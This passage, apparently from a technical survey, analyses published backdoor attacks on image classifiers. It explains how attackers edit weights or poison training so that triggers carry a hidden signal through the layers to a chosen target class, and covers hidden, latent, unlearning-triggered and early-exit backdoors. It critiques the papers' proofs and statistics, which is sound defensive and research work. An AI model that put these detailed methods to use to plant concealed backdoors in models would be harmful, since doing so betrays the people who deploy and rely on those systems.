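If the carrier is in the first layer, the attacker does not even need the search, because the neuron's weights are its gradient. The neuron in the table above, with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1, responds most strongly to the pixels (1, 0, 1, 0), white where the weight is positive and black where it is negative. Its output is then 2, the maximum. A patch that covers all four pixels also gives the same signal in every image, because the neuron receives none of the original image. In a convolutional layer, each neuron receives only a small area of the image, so the patch can be small. The data-free attack by Cao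 and colleagues also starts in the first layer. An attacker who leaves a deep encoder unchanged and starts editing after it, as in the attack by Choudhary and colleagues, cannot use this shortcut.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, without any tampering with the network itself. The change is usually made for one image, but some universal patterns fool a network on many images. The attacker finds these changes with the same kind of gradient search, aimed at the network's output instead of an inner layer. Hong and colleagues describe their meet-in-the-middle attack as unifying adversarial examples and backdoors. In this attack, the trigger changes a hidden layer, and the edited weights carry the change to the output.

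An ordinary patch is easy to distinguish from an adversarial example. In the Swedish traffic-sign test by Gu and colleagues, the trigger lowered the accuracy of the network without a backdoor by only 2.5 percentage points. An optimised trigger is harder to distinguish because the attacker searches for a pattern to which the network responds strongly. Such a pattern might fool the network even if the attacker had never changed the weights.

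Liu and colleagues tried something similar, adjusting the logo to raise the target person's score directly, but report that it performed very poorly. They attribute this to the logo's area of the image having too weak an influence on that score, and to there being no layers after the output to retrain. Other attacks deliberately combine the two methods. AdvTrojan (2021), as Abbasi and colleagues describe it, requires both a poisoned model and a computed change to the input.

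A backdoor can also affect how a network responds to ordinary adversarial examples. Hong and colleagues compared ten networks backdoored by poisoning their training data with ten backdoored by editing their weights by hand. The poisoned networks tended to misclassify adversarial examples as the backdoor's target class, as if training had made that class easier to reach from any input. The hand-edited networks showed no such bias, and they classified more adversarial examples correctly (about 62% against 15% for one network on CIFAR-10). Weight editing can therefore plant a backdoor without making the target class easier to reach in general.

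### How often the trigger works without a backdoor

To find out how much the trigger does by itself, researchers can apply it to the clean model. Eggen and colleagues did this for 16 combinations of model, source class and target class. These are six of them, with the share of triggered images that received the target class:

| Model | Source → target | Clean model | Backdoored model | Difference |
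|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Automobile → truck | 91% | 95% | 4 points |
| Vision Transformer | Truck → automobile | 80% | 90% | 10 points |
| Vision Transformer | Fat tissue → background | 96% | 100% | 4 points |
| Vision Transformer | Basophil → eosinophil | 0% | 89% | 89 points |
| ResNet-18 | Basophil → eosinophil | 19% | 96% | 77 points |
| ResNet-18 | Ship → truck | 33% | 93% | 60 points |

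(Basophils and eosinophils are types of white blood cell.) Across all 16 cases, the trigger succeeded on an average of 53% of images in the clean model and 93% in the backdoored one. In nine cases, it succeeded on more than half the images in the clean model. For automobile to truck, the 95% confidence intervals of the two rates overlap, so the planted change may have contributed almost nothing.

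The natural explanation is that the carrier already leads to the target class. The clean network uses the direction that separates automobiles from trucks to tell them apart, so a pattern that pushes images along it will turn automobiles into trucks whether or not the network has been edited. But this does not explain why the result for basophils was 0%. One possible reason is that Eggen and colleagues set the penalty on large pixel changes separately for each pair, and in the Vision Transformer it was more than 16 times as heavy for basophils as for automobiles. The two cases therefore differ in how freely the trigger could change the image as well as in the classes.

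The triggers of Choudhary and colleagues rarely worked on clean models. The previous section gave the range, and these are the individual rates, with the clean model first and the backdoored model second:

| Dataset | Small convolutional network | ResNet-18 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3% → 99.5% | 1.8% → 93.5% | 18.6% → 99.6% |
| House numbers | 28.6% → 75.5% | 0.9% → 80.4% | 0.4% → 95.5% |
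| German traffic signs | 11.6% → 75.0% | 2.8% → 60.8% | 1.2% → 70.8% |

The averages are 7% and 83%. Low rates on clean models are expected because the search ignores the target class, so the trigger reaches that class in a clean model only by chance, as evidently happened in some runs. The 18.6% for the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-10 is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 35.5 points, so a few runs must have had very high rates and most must have been close to zero.

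### Does the difference measure the planted part?

Subtracting the clean model's rate from the backdoored model's seems a good way to isolate what the attacker planted. Both papers applied the same triggers to both models, so only the weights can account for the gap. Choudhary and colleagues also tested a version of each model with the attack's random noise added but not its signal. Its rates were within one percentage point of the clean model's, which rules out the noise as the cause.

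As another check, Eggen and colleagues varied the strength of the edit for the basophil pair in ResNet-18. The weakest edit gave a success rate of 24%, close to the clean model's 19%. An edit two and a half times as strong gave 88%, and the strongest gave 100%, but by then clean accuracy had fallen from 98% to 81%.

So the difference is a good measure of how much a particular trigger depends on the edit, but a much worse measure of what the attacker gained by editing the weights, because nobody designed the trigger to fool the clean model. These two quantities can be far apart, as in the toy network from the previous section, whose clean image has the features (2, 1, 0, 0). A trigger with signal strength 1 never changes the original network's answer but does change the edited network's, so the subtraction attributes the whole effect to the edit.

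Yet the original network is easy to fool in another way. Lowering feature 1 and raising feature 2 by slightly more than 0.5 each makes it answer B. This moves the features a distance of about 0.71, less than the trigger does. In the edited network, a movement of about 0.23 along the carrier is enough. The edit helps the attacker by reducing the necessary change to about a third of its original size.

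The equivalent experiment on a real model would search for the pattern that sends the most images to the target class in the clean model, under the same limit on pixel changes. Neither paper reports this experiment, so the 0% for basophils means only that a pattern fitted to the edited model did not work on the clean one, and another pattern might have worked.

The low clean-model rates that Choudhary and colleagues report don't show that their triggers are harmless to a clean model either. They include only images classified as the target class, and a trigger designed to move the features as far as possible could cause many other mistakes. The small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 provides weak evidence of this. It misclassifies about 20% of images without a trigger, so if its mistakes were spread evenly, each wrong class would receive about 2%. With the trigger, the target class received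 only 0.3%, so the trigger apparently moved images away from that class.

The subtraction can also understate the edit's strength. If the trigger already fools the clean model on 91% of images, even a perfect backdoor can add only 9 percentage points, so a small difference could come from either a weak edit or a strong one.

It can also err in the other direction, because an edit may send images to the target class without any trigger. In the toy network with *a* = 5, the image with features (2, 1, 0.1, 0.1) went to class B without one. Counting that result as a backdoor success would be a mistake, because the edit has simply damaged the classifier. To correct for this, researchers need to know how often each model gives the target class with and without the trigger. For clean images, both papers report only overall accuracy.

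The correction is small for the attack by Choudhary and colleagues. Clean accuracy fell by at most 9.1 percentage points, so even if every new mistake went to the target class, this would explain only about 10 points of differences that range from 47 to 99. Overall accuracy is less informative for the attacks of Eggen and colleagues, which concern a single source class. In one ResNet-18 test on tissue images, accuracy across nine classes fell from 93% to 84%. If most of the new mistakes were in the source class, they could account for the whole 32-point difference. For basophils in the Vision Transformer, accuracy stayed at 99%, so such mistakes can explain only a small part of the 89-point difference.

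## The intermediate layers: how the signal is carried to the output

After a trigger moves the features along the first carrier, the next layer could lose the signal, because each layer recombines all its inputs and ordinary training does nothing to preserve a pattern that doesn't help separate the classes. To preserve the signal, the attacker can give it a private channel, cut off from the rest of the network, or add it to neurons the network still uses. A private channel keeps clean images from interfering, but the network loses the neurons that the channel replaces. A shared channel keeps the original weights, so clean images produce activity there too, and the attacker has to keep that activity small.

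### Private channels

In *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Qi, Xie and colleagues build the channel as a separate small network. The attacker trains this network, which is very narrow and sometimes only one neuron or filter wide, to output a large number when the trigger is present and a number near zero otherwise. They then replace an equally narrow strip of the victim network with the small network and delete the connections between it and the neurons beside it. The small network's final output feeds the target class's logit.

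The attacker trains the strip of neurons that carries the signal so that clean images barely activate it, and the rest of the network cannot interfere with it. This training requires some images and the victim's architecture, but not the victim's weights, because the strip uses none of the original parameters. The network loses whatever accuracy the removed neurons contributed, which is usually little in a wide network.

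In the attack by Cao and colleagues, the channel is one neuron wide, and the attacker computes its weights directly instead of training them. The first neuron receives pixels only from the trigger's area, and its bias acts as a threshold. Without a bias, the neuron from the previous section, with weights 1, −1, 1 and −1 on four pixels, outputs 2 when the pixels match the trigger (1, 0, 1, 0) exactly. With a bias of −1.5, it outputs 0.5 for an exact match and a nonzero value only if the four pixels differ from the trigger by less than 0.5 in total. Few clean images match the trigger this closely by chance. Each later neuron in the channel receives only the output of the one before it, so no other part of the image can activate it.

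Cao and colleagues use no images, retrain nothing and leave the architecture unchanged. Lv, Yue and colleagues (2023) also call their method "data-free" in *A Data-free Backdoor Injection Approach in Neural Networks*, but they use substitute data in place of the original training data.

### Groups of neurons

Hong and colleagues leave the neurons connected to the rest of the network and change how strongly some of them respond. They find neurons the network can do without by switching off one at a time and measuring accuracy on a small sample of images. Some of these neurons already respond slightly to the trigger.

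For each dispensable neuron, the attacker compares the activations on clean images with those on the same images with the trigger. The two sets of activations form bell curves that overlap a great deal at first, so the attacker picks the neurons with the least overlap and strengthens their incoming weights to separate the curves. If a neuron is more active on clean images than on triggered ones, reversing the signs of those weights reverses the difference. The attacker can then lower each neuron's bias until its typical activation on a sample of clean images is about zero, so that clean images barely activate the group.

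Hong and colleagues replace a few dispensable filters in the first convolutional layer with copies of the trigger, so that these filters respond strongly to it. They record how the layer's output differs between clean and triggered images, use that difference as the pattern for the next layer, and repeat the process through the last convolutional layer.

Every backdoored network in the main results assigned at least 96% of triggered images to the target class, and none lost more than about 3 percentage points of accuracy. However, the results omit combinations of network and trigger in which both the hand-edited backdoor and a poisoned one failed, so the 96% is a minimum among successes. On CIFAR-10, the hand-edited attack reached 100% success with only 50 images, while poisoning needed at least 1,000 for a comparable rate.

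### Directions

A direction is a more general carrier than a group of neurons because it can weight each neuron or feature differently. Choudhary and colleagues use a random, sparse direction in the basic version of their attack. The attacker relies on dilution, rather than a threshold, to keep clean images from activating it strongly. If 512 features are all equally large, a carrier spread evenly over 22 of them picks up 21% of the feature vector's length. With 5,120 features, the same carrier would pick up about 7%.

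In the experiments, the first carrier is sparse only after a change of axes. For example, the direction (1, 1)/√2 has two nonzero entries, but only one on axes rotated by 45 degrees. Any direction is sparse on suitably chosen axes, so calling the carrier sparse in this sense does not identify which weights the edit changes. In the small convolutional network, the planted signal can be spread over all 4,096 incoming weights of an edited neuron. One layer later, the carrier is again an ordinary group of neurons.

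Eggen and colleagues choose a direction that clean images do activate. They train a linear classifier to separate the source class from the target class using activations in the extra layer. They then keep only the largest entries of the direction it finds and amplify the layer's output along it. The network still classifies most clean images correctly because those from the source class start on the source side of the linear classifier's boundary.

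As a simplified example, suppose the target's logit minus the source's logit is the sum of two numbers, one for the image's position along this direction and one for everything else. For a clean source image, each number is −1, so the total is −2. The trigger raises the first number to 0.5, which brings the total to −0.5, and the image stays in the source class. If the attacker then triples the position's influence, the clean image's total falls to −4, further from the target class, but the triggered image's total rises to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which moves it into the target class.

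Images of other classes lack this protection, since they also vary along the direction and the edit exaggerates that variation. Across the eight class pairs that Eggen and colleagues tested in each architecture, overall accuracy fell by an average of about 4 percentage points in ResNet-18 and less than half a point in the Vision Transformer. They conclude that every trained network already contains such channels and that an attacker only has to identify them. The directions do already exist, but unless someone amplifies one, an attacker can use it only to make adversarial examples, not as a backdoor. The edit takes only a modest number of images from the two classes, but the extra layer has to be in place before training, so the attacker must run at least the final part of training.

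### Theorem 6.1: why the signal survives ReLU

A shared carrier works only if the signal gets through each hidden layer's ReLU. Choudhary and colleagues prove in Theorem 6.1 that, under two assumptions, the signal in their attack does so on average.

Take one edited neuron. Let ξ be the multiple of the carrier that the attacker added to its weights, which is positive for the neurons that will form the next carrier, and let τ be the typical size of the concealing noise in each weight. A trigger with signal strength β then changes the neuron's weighted sum by

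β × (ξ + the noise's component along the carrier + the original weights' component along the carrier).

Under the orthogonality assumption, the clean features and the neuron's original weights both have exactly zero component along the carrier, so the original weights drop out of the expression. Under the non-degeneracy assumption, each edited neuron has at least probability c₀ of being active on a clean image, meaning that its weighted sum is above zero.

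What ReLU does with the increase depends on where the neuron starts. If βξ is 2 and the noise is left aside, there are three cases:

| Weighted sum on the clean image | Weighted sum with the trigger | Rise in the neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| −3 | −1 | 0 |

An active neuron passes on the whole increase in its input, because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. An inactive neuron passes on only part of the increase or none of it, but its output cannot fall. In the proof, counting the full increase for active neurons and nothing for inactive ones gives an average rise in output of at least c₀βξ.

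The noise is as likely to work against the signal as with it, and the trigger multiplies it by β too. Since ReLU never changes its output by more than its input changes, the noise can take away at most its own size, which averages about 0.8τ before the multiplication. The result for one neuron is

average rise in output ≥ β(c₀ξ − 0.8τ),

and the theorem adds up these gains over the neurons of the new carrier. With β = 1, ξ = 2, c₀ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5, the rise is at least 0.6.

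The deduction for noise overstates the average loss. In a neuron that is active with and without the trigger, the noise raises the output as often as it lowers it, so its average effect is zero. This average is over many random draws, but a finished model contains only one draw. Each neuron in that model has a fixed error that is the same for every image, and the errors cancel only to the extent that the carrier includes many neurons.

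### Do the assumptions hold?

The bound is useful only if it is above zero. Among neurons with a positive ξ, the average ξ is 0.8 times the typical size of the coefficients, so c₀ times that typical size must exceed τ. In the experiments on the small convolutional network, the coefficients were roughly a hundred times as large as the noise, so c₀ must be above about 1%.

Choudhary and colleagues estimated c₀ from how often each of the 39 edited neurons in this network was active on clean test images. As a cautious figure, they took the rate that nine neurons in ten exceeded. It was 1.1% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on house numbers and 0.0% on German traffic signs. So the theorem guarantees next to nothing on the first two datasets and nothing at all on the traffic signs. (The match is not exact, because the theorem's probability is over the noise for one image, while the estimate is over images for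 one draw of the noise.)

The attack still succeeded on about three-quarters of the triggered traffic signs. Only 6% of the edited neurons, two or three out of 39, were active on at least 5% of clean traffic signs. The most likely explanation is that the trigger lifts inactive neurons above the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues point out that their bound leaves out the resulting gain, which the proof counts as zero.

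If that is what happened, the carrier worked much like the switches of Cao and colleagues, which depend on neurons staying silent until the trigger arrives. The theorem instead favours neurons that are often active on clean images. These relay the signal more reliably, but they also carry ordinary activity towards the target class.

The measured rates were much higher in ResNet-18 and the Vision Transformer, where the paper describes the assumption as "comfortably satisfied". But the heads of those models have only one layer, so the edited neurons are the logits themselves. No ReLU follows them, so whether they are above zero doesn't affect the signal. The assumption matters in only one network, and it barely holds there.

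The orthogonality assumption has better support in the convolutional network, where the theorem relies on it. The original weights' component along the carrier averaged 2% to 6% of their length in that network. The paper says this figure was at or below the level expected of a random sparse carrier in all nine combinations of network and dataset, but ResNet-18 exceeded that level, with 22% to 26% against an expected 21%. The theorem does not apply to ResNet-18.

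The proof holds even though the clean features overlap more with the carrier, because it does not use the assumption about features. The trigger changes a neuron's weighted sum by the same amount regardless of how much of the carrier the clean image already contained.

Applying the theorem repeatedly is not enough to cover a chain of several hidden layers. The theorem assumes that the signal moves activations purely along one carrier, but it concludes only that the component along the next carrier rises. Other neurons may also change, and the following layer receives those changes, so the assumption may not hold there.

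Clean images must excite the later carriers to some degree, because clean features cannot be exactly orthogonal to the carrier after a ReLU. Activations there are never negative, and the new carrier's nonzero entries are all positive, so the clean component is zero only if every neuron in the carrier is inactive. Non-degeneracy requires those neurons to be active some of the time.

Eggen and colleagues object that the result depends on ReLU, while many newer networks use smoother functions such as GELU, which dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. With GELU, the rises in the table above would be about 2.1, 1.6 and −0.2. The proof fails as written because an inactive neuron's output can now fall a little. But active neurons still pass on the signal, so a weaker version of the theorem probably holds.

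### Why the one-neuron path fails in a Vision Transformer

A one-neuron channel works in a convolutional network because each neuron receives a fixed area of the image, so the attacker knows where the signal will be in every layer. A Vision Transformer has no such fixed route. It turns each patch of the image into a token, which is a list of a few hundred numbers. The network bases its answer on an extra token, the class token, which starts with no image content.

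The tokens pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, attention gives every token an average of information from all the tokens, weighted according to what the tokens contain. A small fully connected network then processes each token separately. Both steps add their results to a token's existing numbers rather than replacing them.

In *DF-LoGiT*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Cao and colleagues' attack for DeiT-Small, a Vision Transformer that sorts images into 1,000 classes. They made one coordinate respond to the trigger's patch, used one neuron in each block to amplify that coordinate in the class token, and connected the coordinate to the target class. Clean accuracy fell from 79.8% to 2.1%, and the model assigned none of the triggered test images to the target class.

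The amplifiers act on a different token from the one the trigger affects. DeiT-Small uses 196 patch tokens and a class token. If the class token attended equally to all 197, a signal of 10 in the trigger's token would add only about 0.05 to the average. Attention also mixes the coordinates, so the signal may not arrive in the coordinate the attacker chose.

After each block, Shen and colleagues measured how well this coordinate of the class token distinguished triggered images from clean ones, and the result stayed close to chance. The amplifiers strengthened the coordinate's usual value in every image, which would explain why accuracy collapsed.

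This version comes from a paper presenting a rival attack, so there was little incentive to make it work. It uses the first-layer channel with the strongest weights, which should have helped, and the paper reports the same outcome with other channels and other degrees of amplification. But this version includes no edit that moves the signal from the trigger's token to the class token, so the test shows only that a direct copy of the attack fails, not that a single coordinate is too narrow to carry the signal.

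Shen and colleagues' attack also uses a single coordinate. The attacker edits one attention head, a unit with its own set of attention weights, in the first block. The class token then attends strongly to the trigger's token and copies evidence of the trigger into a reserved coordinate. In the following blocks, the attacker makes attention and the fully connected networks write almost nothing to that coordinate. Since each block only adds to its input, the coordinate stays nearly unchanged until the last block, where a neuron uses it to push the class token towards the target class.

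Clean images barely activate this carrier because almost nothing else can write to it. The attack success rate was at least 99.85% in three Vision Transformers, and clean accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points. Like the attack by Cao and colleagues, this attack requires only the model's weights.

A second version has three trigger patches and activates when any two of them are present. One neuron in the first block does the counting. If each patch contributes 1 when present and 0 when absent, a bias of −1.5 leaves a positive sum only for two or three patches. (Hong and colleagues had already shown that single neurons can act as the logical operations "and", "or" and "not", from which an attacker could in principle assemble any condition.) Shen and colleagues then removed parts of this version to see what each contributed:

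| Version | Accuracy with fewer than two patches | Share of those images sent to the target class | Success with two patches | Success with three patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 78.2% | 0.2% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Evidence not written to the class token | 73.1% | 7.2% | 4.2% | 0.03% |
| Coordinate not protected in later blocks | 53.3% | 32.0% | 68.0% | 95.6% |

Removing the edits that write the evidence to the class token makes the attack fail almost as badly as the transplanted one-neuron path does. If the reserved coordinate is not protected, the later blocks write ordinary image content into it, and the neuron in the last block responds to that content as it would to the signal.

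The false activations are enough to explain the loss of accuracy, though Shen and colleagues attribute it partly to the signal mixing with normal features elsewhere in the network. If 32% of images are wrongly assigned to the target class, and 78% of those would otherwise have been classified correctly, accuracy should fall by 25 percentage points, as it did.

In the poisoned Vision Transformers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied, adding the backdoor direction to the class token in the early layers generally had no effect. The same interference may explain this, since later blocks could still overwrite or remix the added direction.

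### How many layers the attacks edit

Choudhary and colleagues write that their attack moves the signal "layer by layer" to the target. A count of the layers that each attack actually changes gives a more modest picture:

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Layers edited |
|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | The architecture, and images to train the small network | A narrow strip running through the whole network |
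| Cao and colleagues | The weights | One neuron in every layer |
| Hong and colleagues | The weights and a few dozen to a few hundred images | Successive layers from the first onwards, or from a chosen layer onwards in deeper networks |
| Choudhary and colleagues, small convolutional network | The weights and sample images | Two, of which one is intermediate |
| Choudhary and colleagues, ResNet-18 and Vision Transformer | The weights and sample images | The output layer |
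| Shen and colleagues | The weights | All 12 blocks of DeiT-Small |
| Eggen and colleagues | Control of training, and images of two classes | One extra layer, later merged into the output layer |

Even in the small convolutional network, it is unclear how much the one edited hidden layer contributes. A real trigger also changes neurons that the attacker did not edit, and the edited output layer may respond directly to some of those changes. Testing the network with only its output layer edited would separate the two effects, as Shen and colleagues' removals do for their attack, but Choudhary and colleagues report no such test.

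The count for Shen and colleagues is high for a different reason. The attacker edits ten of the twelve blocks, those between the one that writes the signal and the one that uses it, so that they don't interfere with it. The signal travels along connections that every Vision Transformer already has, without being transformed or moved to a new carrier.

In the attacks from 2021 to 2024, neurons and filters carry the planted signal, and successive layers strengthen it and pass it on. The 2026 claim of undetectability relies on random directions instead, and nobody has yet shown a signal being relayed along such directions through two or more hidden layers. This may well be possible, but each extra layer would add noise and give clean images another chance to activate the carrier.

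An attacker who controls training can also shape the hidden layers without building a relay. DEFEAT, an attack published in 2022, poisons training images with faint perturbations that are hard to see, and restricts the network's hidden features during training to keep those of triggered images from becoming too unusual. The restriction does not specify how the signal reaches the target class, so training determines the route. Hong and colleagues do nearly the opposite of DEFEAT by making clean and triggered activations more different.

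## The last step: turning the signal into the target class

The last layer has no ReLU, so a signal that reaches it changes every logit in proportion to the signal's strength. The attack succeeds if the target class then has the highest logit. That depends on how much the signal changes each logit and how far the target's logit was below the highest one without the signal.

### The logit arithmetic

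Suppose the trigger moves the activations entering the last layer by β along the carrier. The logit of class *j* then rises by βℓⱼ, where ℓⱼ is the component of that class's edited weights along the carrier. If zⱼ is the logit without the trigger, the target class *t* overtakes class *j* when

β > (zⱼ − z_t) / (ℓ_t − ℓⱼ),

provided that ℓ_t is larger than ℓⱼ. The numerator is the gap that the target has to close, and the denominator is how much faster the target rises. The condition has to hold for every competing class, as in this example with three classes:

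| Class | Clean logit | Rise per unit of signal | Logit at β = 1 | Logit at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 8 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Dog | 5 | 6 | 11 | 17 |
| Truck (target) | 1 | 9 | 10 | 19 |

At signal strength β = 1, the network predicts "dog", even though the truck logit has risen the most. Truck overtakes cat at β = 0.875 but doesn't overtake dog until β = 1.33 because, although dog starts lower than cat, it rises almost as fast as truck.

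An attacker who can freely choose the weights can make the target's lead very large, as Cao and colleagues do by raising the target's logit and lowering all the others. Choudhary and colleagues give up this freedom because their proof of undetectability requires the added multiples of the carrier to be random draws from a normal distribution. In the basic version of their attack, the attacker makes one draw per class, gives the largest to the target class and distributes the rest at random.

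### How much of a lead the draws provide

With ten classes, the largest draw averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero and the second largest 1.00, so the target leads by 0.54 standard deviations on average. With 43 classes, the averages are about 2.19 and 1.79, and the lead shrinks to 0.40. The signal then has to be about a third stronger to separate the target from the next class by the same amount. The lead also varies between sets of draws. With ten classes, the top two are less than 0.1 apart in about one set in seven.

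Choudhary and colleagues tested the attack on two datasets with ten classes (CIFAR-10 and house numbers) and one with 43 (German traffic signs). These are their results over ten runs, with standard deviations. The last column gives the original network's average margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest logits.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Margin |
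|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1 ± 6.8% | 99.5 ± 0.5% | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3 ± 4.3% | 93.5 ± 7.4% | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer | 97.5% | 97.3 ± 0.1% | 99.6 ± 0.3% | 12.0 |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2 ± 5.5% | 75.5 ± 9.4% | 5.6 |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2 ± 5.2% | 80.4 ± 12.3% | 6.6 |
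| House numbers | Vision Transformer | 96.9% | 95.5 ± 2.9% | 95.5 ± 4.3% | 11.2 |
| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8 ± 7.2% | 75.0 ± 27.0% | 10.8 |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4 ± 3.3% | 60.8 ± 28.7% | 8.1 |
| Traffic signs | Vision Transformer | 98.0% | 97.6 ± 1.0% | 70.8 ± 23.9% | 10.7 |

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the lower success on traffic signs to the larger number of competing classes. The smaller lead fits that explanation, but the number of classes can explain only part of the difference. The small convolutional network's success rate differs by 24 percentage points between CIFAR-10 and the house numbers, which both have ten classes. It hardly changes between the house numbers and the traffic signs, even though the traffic signs have more than four times as many classes.

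The class with the highest clean logit is usually the image's true class, which could have received any draw except the target's, so the target's lead over the second-largest draw is not always the one that matters. Its average lead over a randomly chosen competitor is 1.71 standard deviations with ten classes and 2.24 with 43. Extra classes therefore make it easier for the target to overtake the typical true class, but harder to overtake the class with the second-largest draw.

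Every reported run used a variant called competitor suppression, which assigns the most negative of the remaining draws to the classes whose original weights respond most to the carrier. Large draws then tend to go to classes that respond little, so the lead in the draws no longer equals the lead in the logits. The results therefore don't show how well the basic version works, in which the remaining draws are distributed at random.

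The paper is also unclear about how many classes the attack edited. In the small convolutional network, Choudhary and colleagues changed the weights of only five classes on the ten-class datasets. For the traffic signs they report changing "all 10", although there are 43. For the other two architectures they say they changed every class, but a table lists ten edited neurons on all three datasets. If they edited only ten of the 43 traffic-sign classes, the target's average lead over its closest rival was 0.54, the same as with ten classes.

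The original margins explain some of the pattern. When an image does not already belong to the target class, the signal has to close a gap between the target's logit and the highest logit that is at least as large as the margin. In the small convolutional network, the margin rises from 3.7 to 5.6 to 10.8 across the three datasets, and the attack succeeds most often where the margin is smallest. But the Vision Transformer has a large margin on all three datasets, and its success rate is highest where the margin is largest. How hard a margin of 12 is to overcome depends on how far the signal moves the logits, which Choudhary and colleagues do not report.

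ResNet-18's average of 60.8% has a standard error of about 9 points, given a standard deviation of 28.7 points over ten runs, so the ranking of the three networks on traffic signs is weak evidence of how they compare. An attacker also needs only one good run, and Choudhary and colleagues point out that an attacker can measure how far each candidate trigger moves the features and discard weak ones before editing any weights. This should raise the success rate above these averages.

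### One target, one source or several targets

The attack by Choudhary and colleagues maps every triggered input to one class. This is the most common mapping, and it suits a last layer where the trigger changes the logits by roughly the same amounts for every image.

A backdoor can also apply to a single source class, as in the attacks of Eggen and colleagues. The target class then needs the highest score only on triggered images from the source class, so a weaker signal may be enough. If the attacker wants triggered images of other classes to keep their correct labels, the signal must also be too weak to overcome the margins of those classes.

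In a third kind of mapping, one trigger leads to different targets depending on the image's true class. Rajabi and colleagues write this as a function *g* that assigns each source class *i* a different class g(i). Earlier attacks commonly mapped each class to the next one in the list.

A trigger that adds the same amounts to the logits of every image cannot do this. For example, to turn cats into dogs, the trigger must raise the dog logit more than the cat logit, but to turn dogs into cats, it must do the opposite. The same contradiction arises for any number of classes, because following *g* from class to class always leads back to a class already visited, and each class along the way would need a larger logit increase than the one before it.

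The signal entering the last layer therefore has to differ between classes. In a multi-stage backdoor, a hidden layer could produce that difference by relaying the signal through neurons that are active only for certain classes. Rajabi and colleagues use poisoning and let training determine how the neurons relay the signal.

Some attackers want to choose the target class each time they use the backdoor. Hou and colleagues give the example of an intruder who wants to enter several managers' offices in a company whose doors open by face recognition. One earlier attack used the same patch at different strengths, each leading to its own target. The table of cats, dogs and trucks shows how this could work, since a signal of 1 gives "dog" and a signal of 2 gives "truck". The method is fragile, because if the image's clean dog logit were 1 instead of 5, a signal of 1 would already give "truck".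 Hou and colleagues report that this attack has lower success rates than theirs, although they attribute this to its simple triggers.

When each target class has its own trigger, one trigger may also activate another's carrier. In *SFIBA*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) give every class in the dataset its own trigger and reduce this interference by placing the triggers in different blocks and colour channels of the image. They support the design with a proof that a faint trigger stops working when it is moved to a place that does not overlap with its original position, but the proof has a gap. They show that the target class's probability falls below one half and infer that the network predicts a different class. With more than two classes, however, the target class can still be the most probable one at a probability below one half.

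### Latent backdoors, which the victim's training completes

An attacker can also have the victim unknowingly complete the last step. *Regula Sub-rosa* describes a latent backdoor whose trigger imitates the features of a class that the released model has no output for, such as a particular company employee in a network that recognises celebrities. When the company adapts the network to recognise its own staff, it adds an output for that employee and trains the weights that turn the features into a logit. The trigger works more reliably when the new layer is better at recognising the real employee.

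The researchers tested the attack on digits, traffic signs, faces and irises, using at most 50 images of the target. The adapted models assigned the target class to 96.6% of triggered digits and to all triggered images in the other three tasks. With a single image of the target, the average success rate ranged from 46.6% for digits to 92.4% for faces. The adapted models were nearly as accurate as models adapted from a clean original, except on faces, where accuracy was 91.8% instead of 97.4%.

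The attacker can even target someone who may become important only later. In one test, the attacker prepared backdoors for politicians who might later become president and so be added to a government face recognition system. With one politician as the target, the success rate was 99.8%. The rate stayed close to 100% with up to three targets but fell to about 60% with nine, because the attacker had to fit a separate trigger for each into the same network.

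The method depends on the victim not retraining the altered layers. In the face recognition test, the attacker planted the backdoor in the 14th of 16 layers, and the success rate fell to zero if the victim retrained any earlier layer. In 2019 an attacker could reasonably expect victims not to do this, because popular tutorials recommended retraining only the last layer.

This approach is less likely to work when victims retrain the whole network. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) studies that setting and uses a stricter success rate, which counts an image only if it belongs to another class, the network does not assign it to the target class without the trigger, and adding the trigger changes the answer to the target class.

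One ResNet-50 network sorted microscope images into "tumour" and "no tumour", with "no tumour" as the target class. The 2019 latent backdoor succeeded on 57.0% of images by the usual measure, but on only 1.9% by the stricter one.

Jin and colleagues also designed a backdoor that survives full retraining. Their attacker optimises the trigger on several simulated versions of the victim's model and trains the network on the backdoor and the victim's likely task together. A final round of training hides the backdoor by pushing the target class's logit below that of another class whenever the trigger is present. The victim's training then undoes this suppression. On the microscope images, this backdoor scored 91.9% by the usual measure and 71.8% by the stricter one. On aerial photographs, where the attacker and the victim used different datasets, it scored 94.1% and 87.5%. The attacker still has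 to guess the kind of task and collect suitable images, and Jin and colleagues do not claim that the attack works on unrelated tasks.

Like retraining, machine unlearning, which removes the influence of chosen training examples from a trained model, can activate a backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a backdoor that stays dormant because the training data include camouflage examples that suppress it. The backdoor becomes active when someone uses unlearning to remove the influence of those examples.

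### A backdoor that works only with early exits

Some networks save time by answering before an image has passed through every layer. They have small classifiers attached to several hidden layers and stop at the first one that is confident enough. In *Mind Your Heart*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor that works only after the victim adds these classifiers to an ordinary network.

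The attacker attaches temporary classifiers and trains the earlier layers so that these classifiers assign triggered images to the target class. The attacker also trains the later layers to give normal answers, then removes the temporary classifiers and publishes the network. The signal is present in the earlier layers but has almost no effect on the final logits because the later layers cancel it. The victim's new classifiers receive the activations before this happens. They learn from clean images alone which activations belong to the target class, and triggered images produce similar activations.

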